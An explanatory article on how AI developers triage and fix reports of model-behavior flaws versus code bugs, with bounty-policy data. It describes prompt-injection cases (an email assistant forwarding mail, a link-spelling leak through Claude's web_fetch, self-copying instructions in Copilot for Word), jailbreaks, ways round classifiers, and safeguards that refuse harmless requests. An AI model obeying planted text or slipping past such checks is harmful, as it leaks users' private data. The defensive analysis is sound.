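# How AI developers triage and fix security reports about model behavior

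## What is a security report about model behavior?

A security report is a message in which an outsider tells a company about a way to make its product do something it should not. These reports usually describe a code flaw, a mistake that an engineer can fix by changing the program, and software companies have a settled routine for handling them. AI developers also receive reports of behavioral flaws, which are ways to make a model act against its developer's policy or its user's interest. A behavioral flaw lies in what the model learned in training, so it can exist even when the product's code works as its programmers intended. Triage is deciding whether a report is valid, in scope, new and serious, and who must handle it. Remediation is whatever the developer then changes to remove the flaw or reduce its harm.

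In one invented report, a researcher tells an invoicing software company that any customer with an account can read a stranger's invoice by changing the invoice number in the web address. The server checks that the visitor has logged in but not whose invoice it is. In a second invented report, a researcher writes to the developer of an AI assistant that reads and answers email. The researcher had sent a test mailbox a message that told the assistant to forward recent mail to an outside address. When the mailbox's owner asked for a summary of the day's mail, the assistant forwarded the mail in four out of ten tries.

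Both reports end with private documents in the wrong hands. Only in the invoice case can anyone point to the missing line.

### From intake to closure

The current official advice on handling the invoice report is in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Japan, the Netherlands and Britain. Before any report arrives, the company should publish a disclosure policy that sets out how to report, which systems researchers may test and by what methods, and what they can expect in return. The company may also run a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for valid reports within a published or private scope.

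CISA recommends responding to a new report within a set time, such as two or three business days, and keeping reports out of the customer support queue, where staff may overlook them or disclose them by accident. Someone then checks that the report is in scope and that nobody has sent it before. The check for duplicates assumes that the problem has one fixed cause, an assumption so natural in software that people rarely state it. For example, if two researchers each report that they could read a different stranger's invoice, developers can confirm from the code that both found the same missing check.

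Next an engineer tries to reproduce the problem by logging in with a test account, changing the number, and checking whether somebody else's invoice appears. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* warns that some reports leave out too much for this to work. (CERT/CC is a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates between researchers and vendors, and CVD stands for coordinated vulnerability disclosure.) One success is enough, because reproduction assumes that the same request to the same version brings the same answer every time.

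The severity score usually comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a scale from 0 to 10 that the US nonprofit FIRST maintains. It estimates how much technical damage a flaw can do and how likely exploitation is. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) labels scores from 0.1 to 3.9 low, scores from 4.0 to 6.9 medium, and scores above that high or critical. A single number makes sense if the flaw gives every attacker roughly the same thing, as this one does by giving anyone with an account access to any invoice.

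The patch is a few lines that compare the invoice's owner with the visitor. CISA also wants developers to look for other examples of the same class of mistake, so they should check receipts and delivery notes too. This approach depends on the cause being in a particular place, where a small change can remove it without disturbing the rest of the product. To test the patch, an engineer sends the old request to the new version, and the server refuses it. The engineer doesn't need to repeat the request many times, because the server will keep refusing it as long as the code stays the same. CISA also recommends letting the researcher confirm the fix.

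Until this point, the researcher has normally kept quiet under coordinated disclosure, the practice of telling the vendor first and publishing after a fix or an agreed delay. The company now publishes an advisory with an identifier from CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public list that numbers each recorded software vulnerability so that people can refer to it unambiguously. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), often the vendor itself, assigns the number within a stated scope. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the record must name at least one affected product and should name the fixed versions. The advisory therefore depends on there being one version with the flaw and another without it. A customer who runs the invoicing software on their own server mainly needs to know that version 4.1 is affected and that they should install 4.2.

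A report is closed when nobody has anything left to do. CERT/CC describes the participants as repeatedly asking what they should do about what they know and who else needs to know it, until the answers are "nothing" and "nobody".

The email report fits this routine badly. Four successes in ten tries are not repeatable in the engineer's sense, and no missing line of code explains them. Developers have to work out which part of the assistant went wrong before they can decide what to patch.

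### The parts of a deployed AI system

The model weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and store everything the model has learned. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer, or a business building on the model, places before each conversation. A safety classifier is a separate model that checks requests or outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The harness is the ordinary software around these parts that gives the model tools, permissions and limits. The permissions determine which accounts and files the model may access and whether it must ask before acting. An agent, such as the email assistant, is a model that acts through tools, for example by browsing, running code or sending messages.

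An engineer could trace the email report to any of these parts. The weights are the obvious place to look, since the model learned to follow instructions but did not reliably learn to ignore those that strangers put in the text it reads. But the classifier also let the paragraph through, and the system prompt may not have warned about commands inside emails. The permissions may also be at fault, since they let an assistant meant to summarize mail send it to an unknown address without asking the user. A programmer can change permissions in the usual way, so a report about behavior may well lead to a change in ordinary code.

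*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), a taxonomy of AI security incidents, separates the model, as a "mathematical construct", from the larger AI system, so that a report can record whether an exploit stayed within the model or involved the system around it. The same output can also be judged differently for each. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, give the example of a language model whose documentation says it may produce hate speech, used in a system that adds a detector and comes with a promise to block it. If hate speech gets through, the system has failed, but the model has shown a known limitation.

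Triage staff need details about where a problem occurred. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts, nine of them from AI developers. To fix a flaw, developers need to know the model, its version, the channel through which the reporter reached it, and the location, because local laws differ. Most of the forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box. The name "Claude" covers several model families and versions, modes such as extended thinking, and access through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Each of these may come with its own system prompt and harness, so the triage team may test the wrong setup if a reporter names only the model.

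### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Vendors' policies repeatedly name two attacks on models, prompt injection and jailbreaks. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) classified 140 AI-specific vulnerabilities named in such policies and counted prompt injection 14 times and jailbreaks 11 times. People often use the two terms interchangeably, which causes trouble at triage because the attacks have different victims.

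A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The user wants help that the model should refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon, and frames the request so that the model complies. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, which makes it far more useful to an attacker than one that works for a single request. The user has no complaint, because they get what they asked for. If harm follows, it falls on whoever the user goes on to hurt, and the developer finds that its safeguards failed to enforce its policy.

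Prompt injection is text that a model wrongly follows as an instruction. In direct injection, the user types the text. For example, a user might get a shop's customer service bot to ignore its system prompt and promise a refund that the shop never offered, at the shop's expense. In indirect injection, the text is in a web page, email or file that the model reads for its user, as in the email report. The target is then the user, who only asked for a summary, and the attacker may never have used the product.

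The categories overlap. Blue41's *Prompt injection 101*, from researchers at KU Leuven, treats jailbreaking as an attacker's goal and injection as a method for achieving that goal or others, such as phishing, leaking confidential data or running malicious code. How much an injection matters depends on what the model can access. Cattell and colleagues observe that an injection may put nothing at risk in a basic chatbot, while a system with access to someone's email or calendar must have defenses. It therefore seems a little odd that *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* files prompt injection under the AI model rather than the AI system, since the model makes the same mistake in both products and the damage depends on the system's permissions.

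### Flaw, vulnerability, hazard and incident

The literature on reporting uses four words, with different meanings, for what a reporter has found. Longpre and colleagues define a *flaw*, the broadest term, as any conditions or behaviors that allow a breach of a policy, written or merely understood, on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using an AI system. A flaw can exist without an attacker and before anyone is harmed. An *incident* is a real-world event that has already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy. Their definitions of *hazard* and *vulnerability* both begin with "a set of conditions that may lead to an incident" and differ only in who uses the word. Safety engineers speak of hazards, and security professionals speak of vulnerabilities when they discuss threats to software. In practice, the difference is mostly whether the danger needs an adversary.

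The traditional security sense of *vulnerability* is narrower. The CVE Program defines it as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability (for example, by leaking data, changing it, or stopping the service). A broader clause in the definition covers conditions that allow a violation of security policy. Whether behavioral flaws belong on the CVE list is disputed, and the answer depends partly on how broadly one reads that clause.

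The missing invoice check is a vulnerability by any of these definitions. Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* mentions, among other real-world harms, a chatbot that gives a distressed person bad mental health advice. The advice reveals a flaw but not a vulnerability in the traditional sense, because nobody attacked anything, no data leaked and the service stayed up. An agent that has permission to delete files, and sometimes goes too far when asked to tidy a folder, is a hazard even if nobody has lost a file yet. If it deletes a user's photographs, that is an incident, even though no attacker was involved.

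Jailbreaks are harder to classify. They involve an adversary, but the model answers the person who asked, and no third party's data leaks or changes. Whether getting a model to explain weapons exposes a vulnerability depends on whether the rule against it counts as a security policy. The email injection is much closer to the old idea of a vulnerability, since an attacker exploits it and confidential mail gets out, though its cause still lies largely in what the model learned.

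Writers disagree on the standard for deciding whether a model's behavior is a flaw. Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behavior outside the intent and scope of the model's design, which they want developers to record in a model card, a standard document on what a model is for and where it fails. Under this definition, the same output can be a flaw in one model but not in another. Their example is a model that the French company Mistral released with a sparse card for others to build into their own systems, which gives a reporter little basis for calling its behavior a flaw. The definition gives triage staff a clear standard to check, but it lets a developer reduce the number of possible flaws by promising less. Longpre and colleagues avoid this problem by including implicit policies in the standard, but then someone has to decide what those policies were. *Building Trust*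 (2024) instead distinguishes security flaws from safety hazards and proposes tracking the hazards separately.

A single bad answer is often not a flaw. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss some spam, and Cattell and colleagues point out that a report of one missed email is of little use to the vendor, who may do no more than add it to the training data. Even thousands of missed emails may change little, but a report that describes an easy way to get past the filter is useful. Cattell and colleagues also allow that some failures are so unacceptable to the developer that one occurrence is enough to count as a flaw. For flaws in a model's outputs, Longpre and Appel recommend that the reporter include statistics on how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts. The four-in-ten figure in the email report is a small-scale example of such a statistic.

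FLARE-AI, the reporting form that Longpre and colleagues built, accepts all four kinds and sorts them with yes-or-no questions at the start. The questions cover whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether the matter involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question sends the reporter to the proper authorities instead of through the form, because even holding the evidence may be a crime. For the email report, the answers would be no to past harm, since the researcher tried the flaw only on a test mailbox, and yes to bad intent. Most existing channels leave this sorting to the reporter. OpenAI, for instance, takes vulnerabilities through the bounty platform Bugcrowd and content that breaks its policies through its own form, so a researcher has to classify the problem before knowing where to send it.

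## Why can't a flaw in model behavior be patched and closed like a code bug?

The routine that closes the invoice report gives no clear result for the email report, even if everyone agrees the model is at fault. There are several technical reasons for this, and they don't all apply equally to jailbreaks and prompt injections.

### No line to edit

In the invoicing program, the check that a user owns an invoice belongs in the function that fetches it. A model has no equivalent place for a fix, because no entry in its file of weights is the rule about emails. The model turns the text it receives into numbers and runs them through billions of weights. The weights that lead the email assistant to obey a stranger's request to forward mail also help it obey the same request from the mailbox's owner.

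Developers can instead train the model further, for example on thousands of emails with planted commands, and reward it for ignoring them. This changes many weights slightly and makes the bad behavior less likely. Cattell and colleagues note that dealing with a problem in a model may require retraining it, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose. The patching step therefore fails for both jailbreaks and injections. The search for similar mistakes that CISA recommends also fails, because nobody can read through the weights, as a programmer reads code, to find other situations in which the assistant would obey a stranger.

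Training is slow, so developers often make the first change elsewhere. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a system card (a report on a model's tests) for its Mythos 5 model. According to the card, updates to the system prompt on claude.ai had largely dealt with some problems in the model's behavior, and Anthropic was working on them in training for future releases. A new system prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so a business that uses the same model through the programming interface with its own system prompt presumably still has the problems.

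### Chance in every answer

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the email assistant, after reading the planted command, has a 40% chance of forwarding the mail and a 60% chance of just writing the summary. A researcher who tries ten times will see about four leaks. The engineer who receives the report and tries once will more likely than not see an ordinary summary.

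If the developer can turn down the randomness so that the software always picks the most likely token, the same mailbox will give more consistent results. But one extra newsletter in the mailbox could still reverse the result.

Reproducing a reported flaw is the step that works least well for model behavior. The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition with British and American government institutes and several AI developers, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran a selection of the successful attacks, and many failed against the same model they had beaten before. At least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models,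 but a vendor that tests a genuine report only once still has a fair chance of seeing nothing. Some of the drop is probably because contestants could try an attack several times and submit it after a lucky run, but outside researchers can do the same before they write to a vendor.

Testing a patch is difficult for the same reason. One refusal after the change doesn't show that the flaw is gone, and Cattell and colleagues point out that models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states. Developers may therefore describe a fix as a rate. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a jailbreak that had prompted US export controls is now blocked by a new classifier "in over 99% of cases". That may be a very good result for a classifier, but a company wouldn't close a report about an access bug in its server if the patch blocked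 unauthorized users only that often.

Whether a jailbreak or an injection works depends partly on chance. This is less of an obstacle for a jailbreaker, who can ask again, than for the sender of an injection, who may have to wait until the victim next asks for a summary.

### Instructions and data in one text

Prompt injection has a cause of its own, which is easiest to see by comparing it with SQL injection, an older flaw in websites. SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. Suppose a shop's website pastes whatever a visitor types into its search box into an SQL command. A visitor who types SQL instead of a product name can get the database to run it. A parameterized query prevents this by giving the database the command with a placeholder and supplying the visitor's text separately. The database then treats that text as something to look for, even if it contains SQL.

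Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterized queries, which keep data separate from instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent. He gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve the application. The model receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's line as one run of tokens and only predicts the next token. Developers have tried detecting injections, marking which text is data, and training models to put real instructions first. David C sees all of these as attempts to add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make, and he thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the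 way parameterized queries fixed SQL injection.

Developers put markers around each part of the text to show whether it comes from the system prompt, the user or the model itself. Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied how closely models follow these markers, in work that the software developer Simon Willison summarized on his weblog in June 2026. The researchers found that models seem to rely more on a passage's style than on its markers. Text in the user's part could pass for a model's private reasoning if it was written in the same style. When the researchers reworded such passages to remove the style but keep the meaning, the average success rate of attacks using them fell from 61% to 10%.

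The example Willison quotes from this research is a jailbreak, so the mixing of sources can help jailbreakers too. But they don't need it, because users are allowed to give the model instructions, and a jailbreaker only has to get the model to accept a bad one.

Developers have no fix that removes a whole class of flaws in model behavior, as they do for some code bugs. A website owner can permanently close every report of this kind of SQL injection by using parameterized queries throughout, but the developer of an email assistant can only make prompt injections succeed less often.

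Some developers have made attacks succeed much less often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, its leading public model in September, includes results on a benchmark of attacks that Gray Swan collected in its competitions. An attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one try and 1.0% of the time with fifteen. With fifteen tries, the rate was 9.2% for the best model from another developer and between 24% and 53% for most of the rest. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, reports higher rates, with an average of 19.6% of attacked runs ending in compromise. GPT-5 was compromised in 26.3% of runs, the newer GPT-5.4 in 12.6% and the small GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%, so more capable models are not reliably safer. The two benchmarks use different attacks and different models, some of them old, so I don't think their results contradict each other.

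### Endless rewordings

Suppose the developer answers the email report by blocking any message that contains the researcher's phrase about forwarding mail. An attacker can then call the forwarding a backup, or make the request in Portuguese. David C warns against blocklists because an attacker can rephrase a request in infinitely many ways. An attacker can also vary the invoice request by trying one invoice number after another, but the new check stops every attempt because it compares the invoice's owner with the visitor, whatever the number. Developers have no such check for what the sender of an email is trying to achieve. A safety classifier comes closest, but it is itself a model, and some wordings will get past it.

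After a patch, the old request can fail while a paraphrase still works, so developers have to measure whether a fix carries over to other wordings. Checking for duplicates is also less reliable, because no shared line of code shows that two differently worded reports have the same cause. This applies to both jailbreaks and prompt injections. In the Gray Swan competition, Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the agent's situation as a simulation with a control panel. Together, these attacks worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and against nine models. A triage team could reasonably count them as one flaw, or as one for each model.

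Tests with a fixed list of attacks miss many that an adaptive attacker would find. On coding tasks in the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers with fifteen tries got through Fable 5.1's defenses only 0.3% of the time. Anthropic also reports tests with Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns to write its own injections. The stronger of two versions succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts, and at least once in 38 of 40 coding scenarios. An extra safeguard that inspects what tools return before the model acts on it cut the success rate to 12.80%, but Shade still got through at least once in 36 scenarios. Anthropic calls this test highly permissive, which is fair because Shade had trained on the same 40 scenarios and had 200 tries at each, an advantage few real attackers have.

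Attackers can also switch to a different kind of attack from the one tested. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions. In August 2026 Anthropic published an outside evaluation in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three models in this mode. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and less than three weeks later he wrote about an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who put its success rate at 80%. Rehberger had got the agent to unpack an archive and then run innocent-looking code that loaded a harmful file from the archive. Willison later agreed with a reader that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never treated a stranger's text as an instruction.

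### No exact specification

"Customers may see only their own invoices" is an exact rule, and a programmer can write a test for it. A rule against helping people make poisons is much less exact. If a parent asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, the answer is safety advice, but it also explains how a toxic gas forms. The developer wants the model to answer that question but refuse questions about quantities and methods, and there is no sharp line between the two.

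This makes it hard to decide whether a report is valid, particularly for jailbreaks. In a dispute over Fable 5, SecurityWeek reported, Anthropic examined a researcher's examples and concluded that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the others held only general, already public information. No test can settle the second objection, because it depends on how much help counts as harmful. Cattell and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with Facebook's systems against hate speech, spam and harassment. The rules are so intricate that outsiders can't easily tell a violation from an understandable mistake, and a company may reject a valid report on statistical grounds that nobody else can verify.

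Prompt injections are usually easier to judge, since nobody wants an assistant to forward their mail to a stranger. But a colleague's email may ask the reader to put a meeting in the calendar, and some users would want the assistant to add it. Even in a test with planted attacks, the number counted as successful depends on how the runs are judged. In *INFUSE*, a language model judged 19.6% of attacked runs to be compromised, while fixed checks flagged 15.4%.

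### Side effects on harmless requests

The owner check doesn't inconvenience anyone who has a right to the invoice. But an email assistant that has learned to ignore instructions in emails may still ignore them when its user tells it to do whatever Anna asks in her last message. Measures against jailbreaks have a similar drawback. In tests of coding requests related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more requests that it should have accepted. Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, including those where they were right to catch a request.

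A software team can run its existing tests on a patch and release it if they pass. Changing a model or a classifier to fix a flaw can also make it refuse harmless requests, so the team has to decide how many of those refusals to accept, and may decide to leave the flaw unfixed.

One safeguard can also weaken another. When a classifier detects a risky cybersecurity request to Fable 5.1, it passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the tests with the stronger version of Shade, about 64% of requests went to the older model. Every successful injection came through those requests, and none through the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The comparison may overstate Fable 5.1's resistance, because the requests that set off the classifier were not a random sample. Still, a measure against dangerous requests seems to have left the product more open to injection, and Anthropic says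 it is working on how its classifiers interact. Rehberger saw something similar in Claude Code. In a few runs, the agent noticed the harmful program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

### The case for calling it an ordinary vulnerability

These difficulties don't settle whether AI vulnerabilities differ in kind from others. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li set out two views. One is that AI vulnerabilities may be special because they exploit rules that a model inferred from data, which traditional threat models don't cover. The other is that the mechanism may matter less than whether the failure violates a security property such as confidentiality. On the second view, a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it works through a database or a language model.

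There are good reasons to treat a flaw in model behavior as an ordinary vulnerability. People whose mail has gone to a stranger have lost the same thing and need the same warning whether the cause was a model's behavior or a code bug. Learned behavior could also meet the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability. Security engineers already deal with chance in race conditions, flaws that appear only when two operations happen to run in a certain order, and they reproduce them by trying many times. Blocklists were a poor defense against SQL injection too. Ordinary vulnerabilities can also resist fixing for years. David C himself recalls that SQL injection, first described in the 1990s, peaked around 2010, and that it took a decade of compromises and leaks to bring better defaults.

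This view also directs attention to things engineers can repair. In January 2026 Willison described a real case like the invented email report. Someone asked Superhuman AI, an email assistant, to summarize recent mail, and an injection in one message made it send the contents of dozens of others to an attacker's Google form. Willison traced the leak to a security rule that let the product load images from a Google address, which the attacker could use to submit data to the form. Engineers can edit such a rule because it is ordinary code. Superhuman treated the report as a high priority and issued a fix.

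David C argues that prompt injection is different, but his advice is much the same. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix the classic version of this flaw, but he considers language models inherently confusable. He therefore wants ordinary, predictable software to limit what the system can do, and he likes the suggestion that a model reading a stranger's text should have no more privileges than the stranger. If the remaining risk is too high, he says, the task may not suit a language model.

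The outcome-based view helps less with jailbreaks, because they don't leak anyone's data and the harmful output arrives through the model's reply, which the developer can't shut off. The choice of view also affects companies' published disclosure policies. Piao, Woods and Li argue that if AI vulnerabilities are special, these policies should address them specifically, whereas a company that sees them as ordinary may feel no need to change its policy, provided that reporters can describe them as violations of traditional security goals.

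### A leak through links

We can test both views against a report about Claude's chat product, which Willison described in July 2026. Claude could draw on memories of a user's earlier conversations and read web pages with a tool called web_fetch. An attacker might therefore plant text on a page telling Claude to put private details into a web address and visit it, so that the details would appear in the attacker's server log. Anthropic had foreseen this, so ordinary code in the harness let web_fetch open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned.

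Ayush Paul found that Claude's web_fetch tool would also open links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site whose pages linked to one another letter by letter, with text claiming that Claude had to spell out its user's name to get in. Claude could do this by following the site's links, without composing an address, and the order of the links it chose revealed the name. Paul obtained a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally. It blocked the attack by stopping web_fetch from following links on the pages it fetches.

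Treated as a data leak, this report fits the ordinary routine well. The new version of the rule closes the gap, and an engineer can confirm this by asking the tool to open such a link and checking that the request is blocked. Rewording the page can't get around the rule, because the code doesn't take the page's text into account. As a side effect, Claude can no longer follow a useful link on a page that its user asked it to read, but anyone can predict exactly where that will happen.

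The same finding stays open if it is treated as a report that Claude follows instructions on strangers' web pages. The fix did not make the model less likely to do that, and a similar page could still lead it to give the user bad advice or misuse another tool. A triage team that wants to close the report has to write down which of the two problems it has fixed.

Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that reached personal accounts in June 2026, limits the outbound network requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI says the setting doesn't keep prompt injections out of the material ChatGPT reads, and that they could still affect the accuracy of its answers. Willison welcomed the setting because its limits don't depend on a model's judgment, but he inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings lack robust protection against a determined attacker.

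Closing the channel an attack uses is a workable fix only if the product can do without that channel. In July 2026 Willison wrote about Håkon Måløy's attack on Copilot for Word, Microsoft's writing assistant. Hidden instructions in a source document could make Copilot alter the text it was drafting and copy the instructions into the new document, where they could affect the next person who used it as a source. Copilot can't do without this channel, because it is the document the user asked for. Microsoft had 144 days to work on a fix before publication, and Willison found no mitigation that covered the whole class of attack.

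## Which behavior reports do bug bounty programs accept?

Before an engineer tries to reproduce a behavior report, the company has to decide whether it accepts reports of that kind. Researchers often can't tell in advance whether it does. Piao, Woods and Li reviewed the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors for *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Of the two main attacks on models, prompt injection was eligible in 10 of the 14 policy mentions and jailbreaks in only 3 of 11.

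### The policies of 264 vendors

Piao, Woods and Li took their vendors from the market research firm Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories. The sample includes companies that develop models, build applications on them or sell tools for training them, but not businesses that just put a chatbot on their website. For each vendor, the researchers checked security.txt files (a standard way for a website to publish its security contact), the main bounty platforms and ordinary web search. About 40% of the vendors ran a bug bounty, 16% had a policy for accepting reports but paid nothing, and 21 vendors offered little more than an email address. Model developers did better than the rest, with only 8% having no reporting channel, compared with 68% of data science and machine learning platforms.

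The researchers then recorded which AI flaws each policy declared eligible or excluded. These are the counts for some of the types:

| Type of flaw | Eligible | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
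| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (made-up answers) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors most readily accept flaws that they define by what the attacker gains, such as another customer's data. This fits the view that an AI flaw is an ordinary vulnerability if it has the same result as one. It also suggests that researchers should describe the result first. "Your assistant sends private mail to strangers" fits more policies than "your assistant is open to prompt injection", even if the evidence is the same.

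The counts are small and reflect what vendors wrote in their policies, not what their triage teams decided. For example, Cursor, which makes a coding agent, didn't mention AI flaws in its policy, but it has patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through the agent.

Piao, Woods and Li sort the vendors into three profiles:

- The 46 *proactive* vendors clarify how they treat AI reports. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, invite such reports and describe what counts. Another 29, including Amazon and Apple, mostly add AI products or attack types to an existing list. The other eight, which included OpenAI at the time, send AI issues to a separate form or address that pays nothing.
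- The 115 *silent* vendors have some way to report vulnerabilities but no rules on AI. For 49 of them, the bounty platform's own form offers AI categories, so a researcher can file a report without knowing whether the company accepts it.
- The 103 *restrictive* vendors are mostly the 96 with no channel. Only seven explicitly refuse AI reports, as Tripadvisor does.

The last label is a little misleading because it covers both a startup that never published a security contact and a company that considered AI reports and turned them down.

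Only 33 bounty programs published what they pay for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same for AI flaws as for conventional ones. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. No program's top reward for an AI flaw was higher than its top reward for a conventional one.

Some vendors also explained their exclusions. Eight wanted a demonstrable impact, and seven considered the behavior normal for a language model. Five said the flaws can't be reproduced reliably, four accepted the risk as low, and two, including OpenAI, said nobody can patch these flaws directly.

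### Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks

Google has explained why it excludes jailbreaks in more detail than most. It began paying for flaws in its generative AI products in October 2023 but left jailbreaks out. A year later, Brown and Jaycox (2024) gave three reasons in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*.

A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so its impact on users is hard to assess. A bug bounty program that measures only this impact will miss the harm that a jailbreak can do to other people.

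Brown and Jaycox also point out that jailbreaks are hard to deduplicate, which matters because Google pays only the first person to report a flaw. If one researcher gets past the safeguards by posing as a teacher and another by posing as a novelist, Google has to decide whether they reported the same flaw.

Their remaining reason is that a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so fully mitigating them may be infeasible. A company that paid a flat price for each could pay for years without making the model much safer. But Google pays for other problems that it doesn't expect to eliminate. Its abuse program covers features that people can misuse, a risk that Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* describe as "often inherent to product features". Google usually keeps the feature and adds protections against misuse at scale. It could treat jailbreaks the same way, at least the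 serious ones.

Duplicates and endless variants are just as much of a problem for prompt injections, which Google later excluded too. In October 2025 it opened a dedicated AI program that leaves out prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google still encourages people to report all three. Piao, Woods and Li's counts don't include this change because their data end in August 2025.

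The exclusion is probably narrower than it sounds. McDade (2025) reported in *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* that Google pays up to $20,000, before bonuses, for "rogue actions" in flagship products such as Search, Gemini and Gmail. An injection would presumably qualify if it made Gemini do something harmful in a victim's account, but not if it only made Gemini say something odd.

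AI reports seem to have been about as useful to Google as other reports. Brown and Jaycox counted more than 140 in the first year, and about one in six led a product team to make a change, similar to the rate across Google's bounties. Google had paid more than $50,000 for them by then. SecurityWeek put the total paid for flaws in AI products at more than $430,000 by October 2025, though the two figures may not cover the same kinds of report.

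Brown and Jaycox ask researchers to send detailed reports to the bounty site first, but say researchers may also use the feedback buttons in Google's products. These buttons seem unsuitable for serious reports, because someone who has found an attack that works in three conversations out of ten needs to send the transcripts and settings, answer an engineer's questions and agree on when to publish. Brown and Jaycox write that even a well-written report with a clear screen recording sometimes isn't enough for Google to reproduce a problem. A feedback button also resembles the customer support queue that CISA advises against. It may work well enough for reporting a single offensive answer, where the developer mainly wants to know how often users see such answers.

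Google planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, partly to work out how to rate their impact and recognize duplicates.

### OpenAI's change of policy

OpenAI's bug bounty program used to exclude nearly all reports about model behavior. In July 2024 its bounty page listed issues that were not eligible for a reward, including jailbreaks, getting the model to write malicious code, and hallucinations in which the model only appears to run a program. OpenAI explained that model safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. It asked people to report these issues through a separate form so that its researchers could use the reports to improve the model.

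Even then, OpenAI made an exception for issues with a directly verifiable security impact on one of its services, so a prompt injection that exposed another user's data might have qualified. However, the exception came after a long list of exclusions.

OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty on March 25 for risks that don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. It accepts reports of text that hijacks another person's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful, if the attack works at least half the time. The email report, with four successes in ten tries, would fall just short of that threshold. Other harmful actions by OpenAI's agents are eligible if the harm is plausible and material. The program also accepts reports of answers that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning, and of ways to evade account restrictions such as bans.

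Jailbreaks are still out of scope. OpenAI's examples are a model that uses rude language or returns information that is easy to find with a search engine. These are easy to justify excluding, but they don't explain why jailbreaks that produce something dangerous should also be excluded. OpenAI has private programs for some of those.

OpenAI still partly holds its old objection about fixes. For problems outside the listed categories, it considers a reward only if there is a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, researchers can earn the top reward, up to $7,500, for a severe and consistently reproducible issue if they include clear steps or mitigations. Requiring a fix favors problems that OpenAI can solve in the harness, because an outsider can suggest that an agent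 ask before it sends an email but can't inspect the model's weights or suggest how to retrain it.

The first payments were small. DIGIT, a technology news site, found two rewards averaging $500 within days of the launch, which was close to the average of about $591 in OpenAI's older security bounty over the previous three months.

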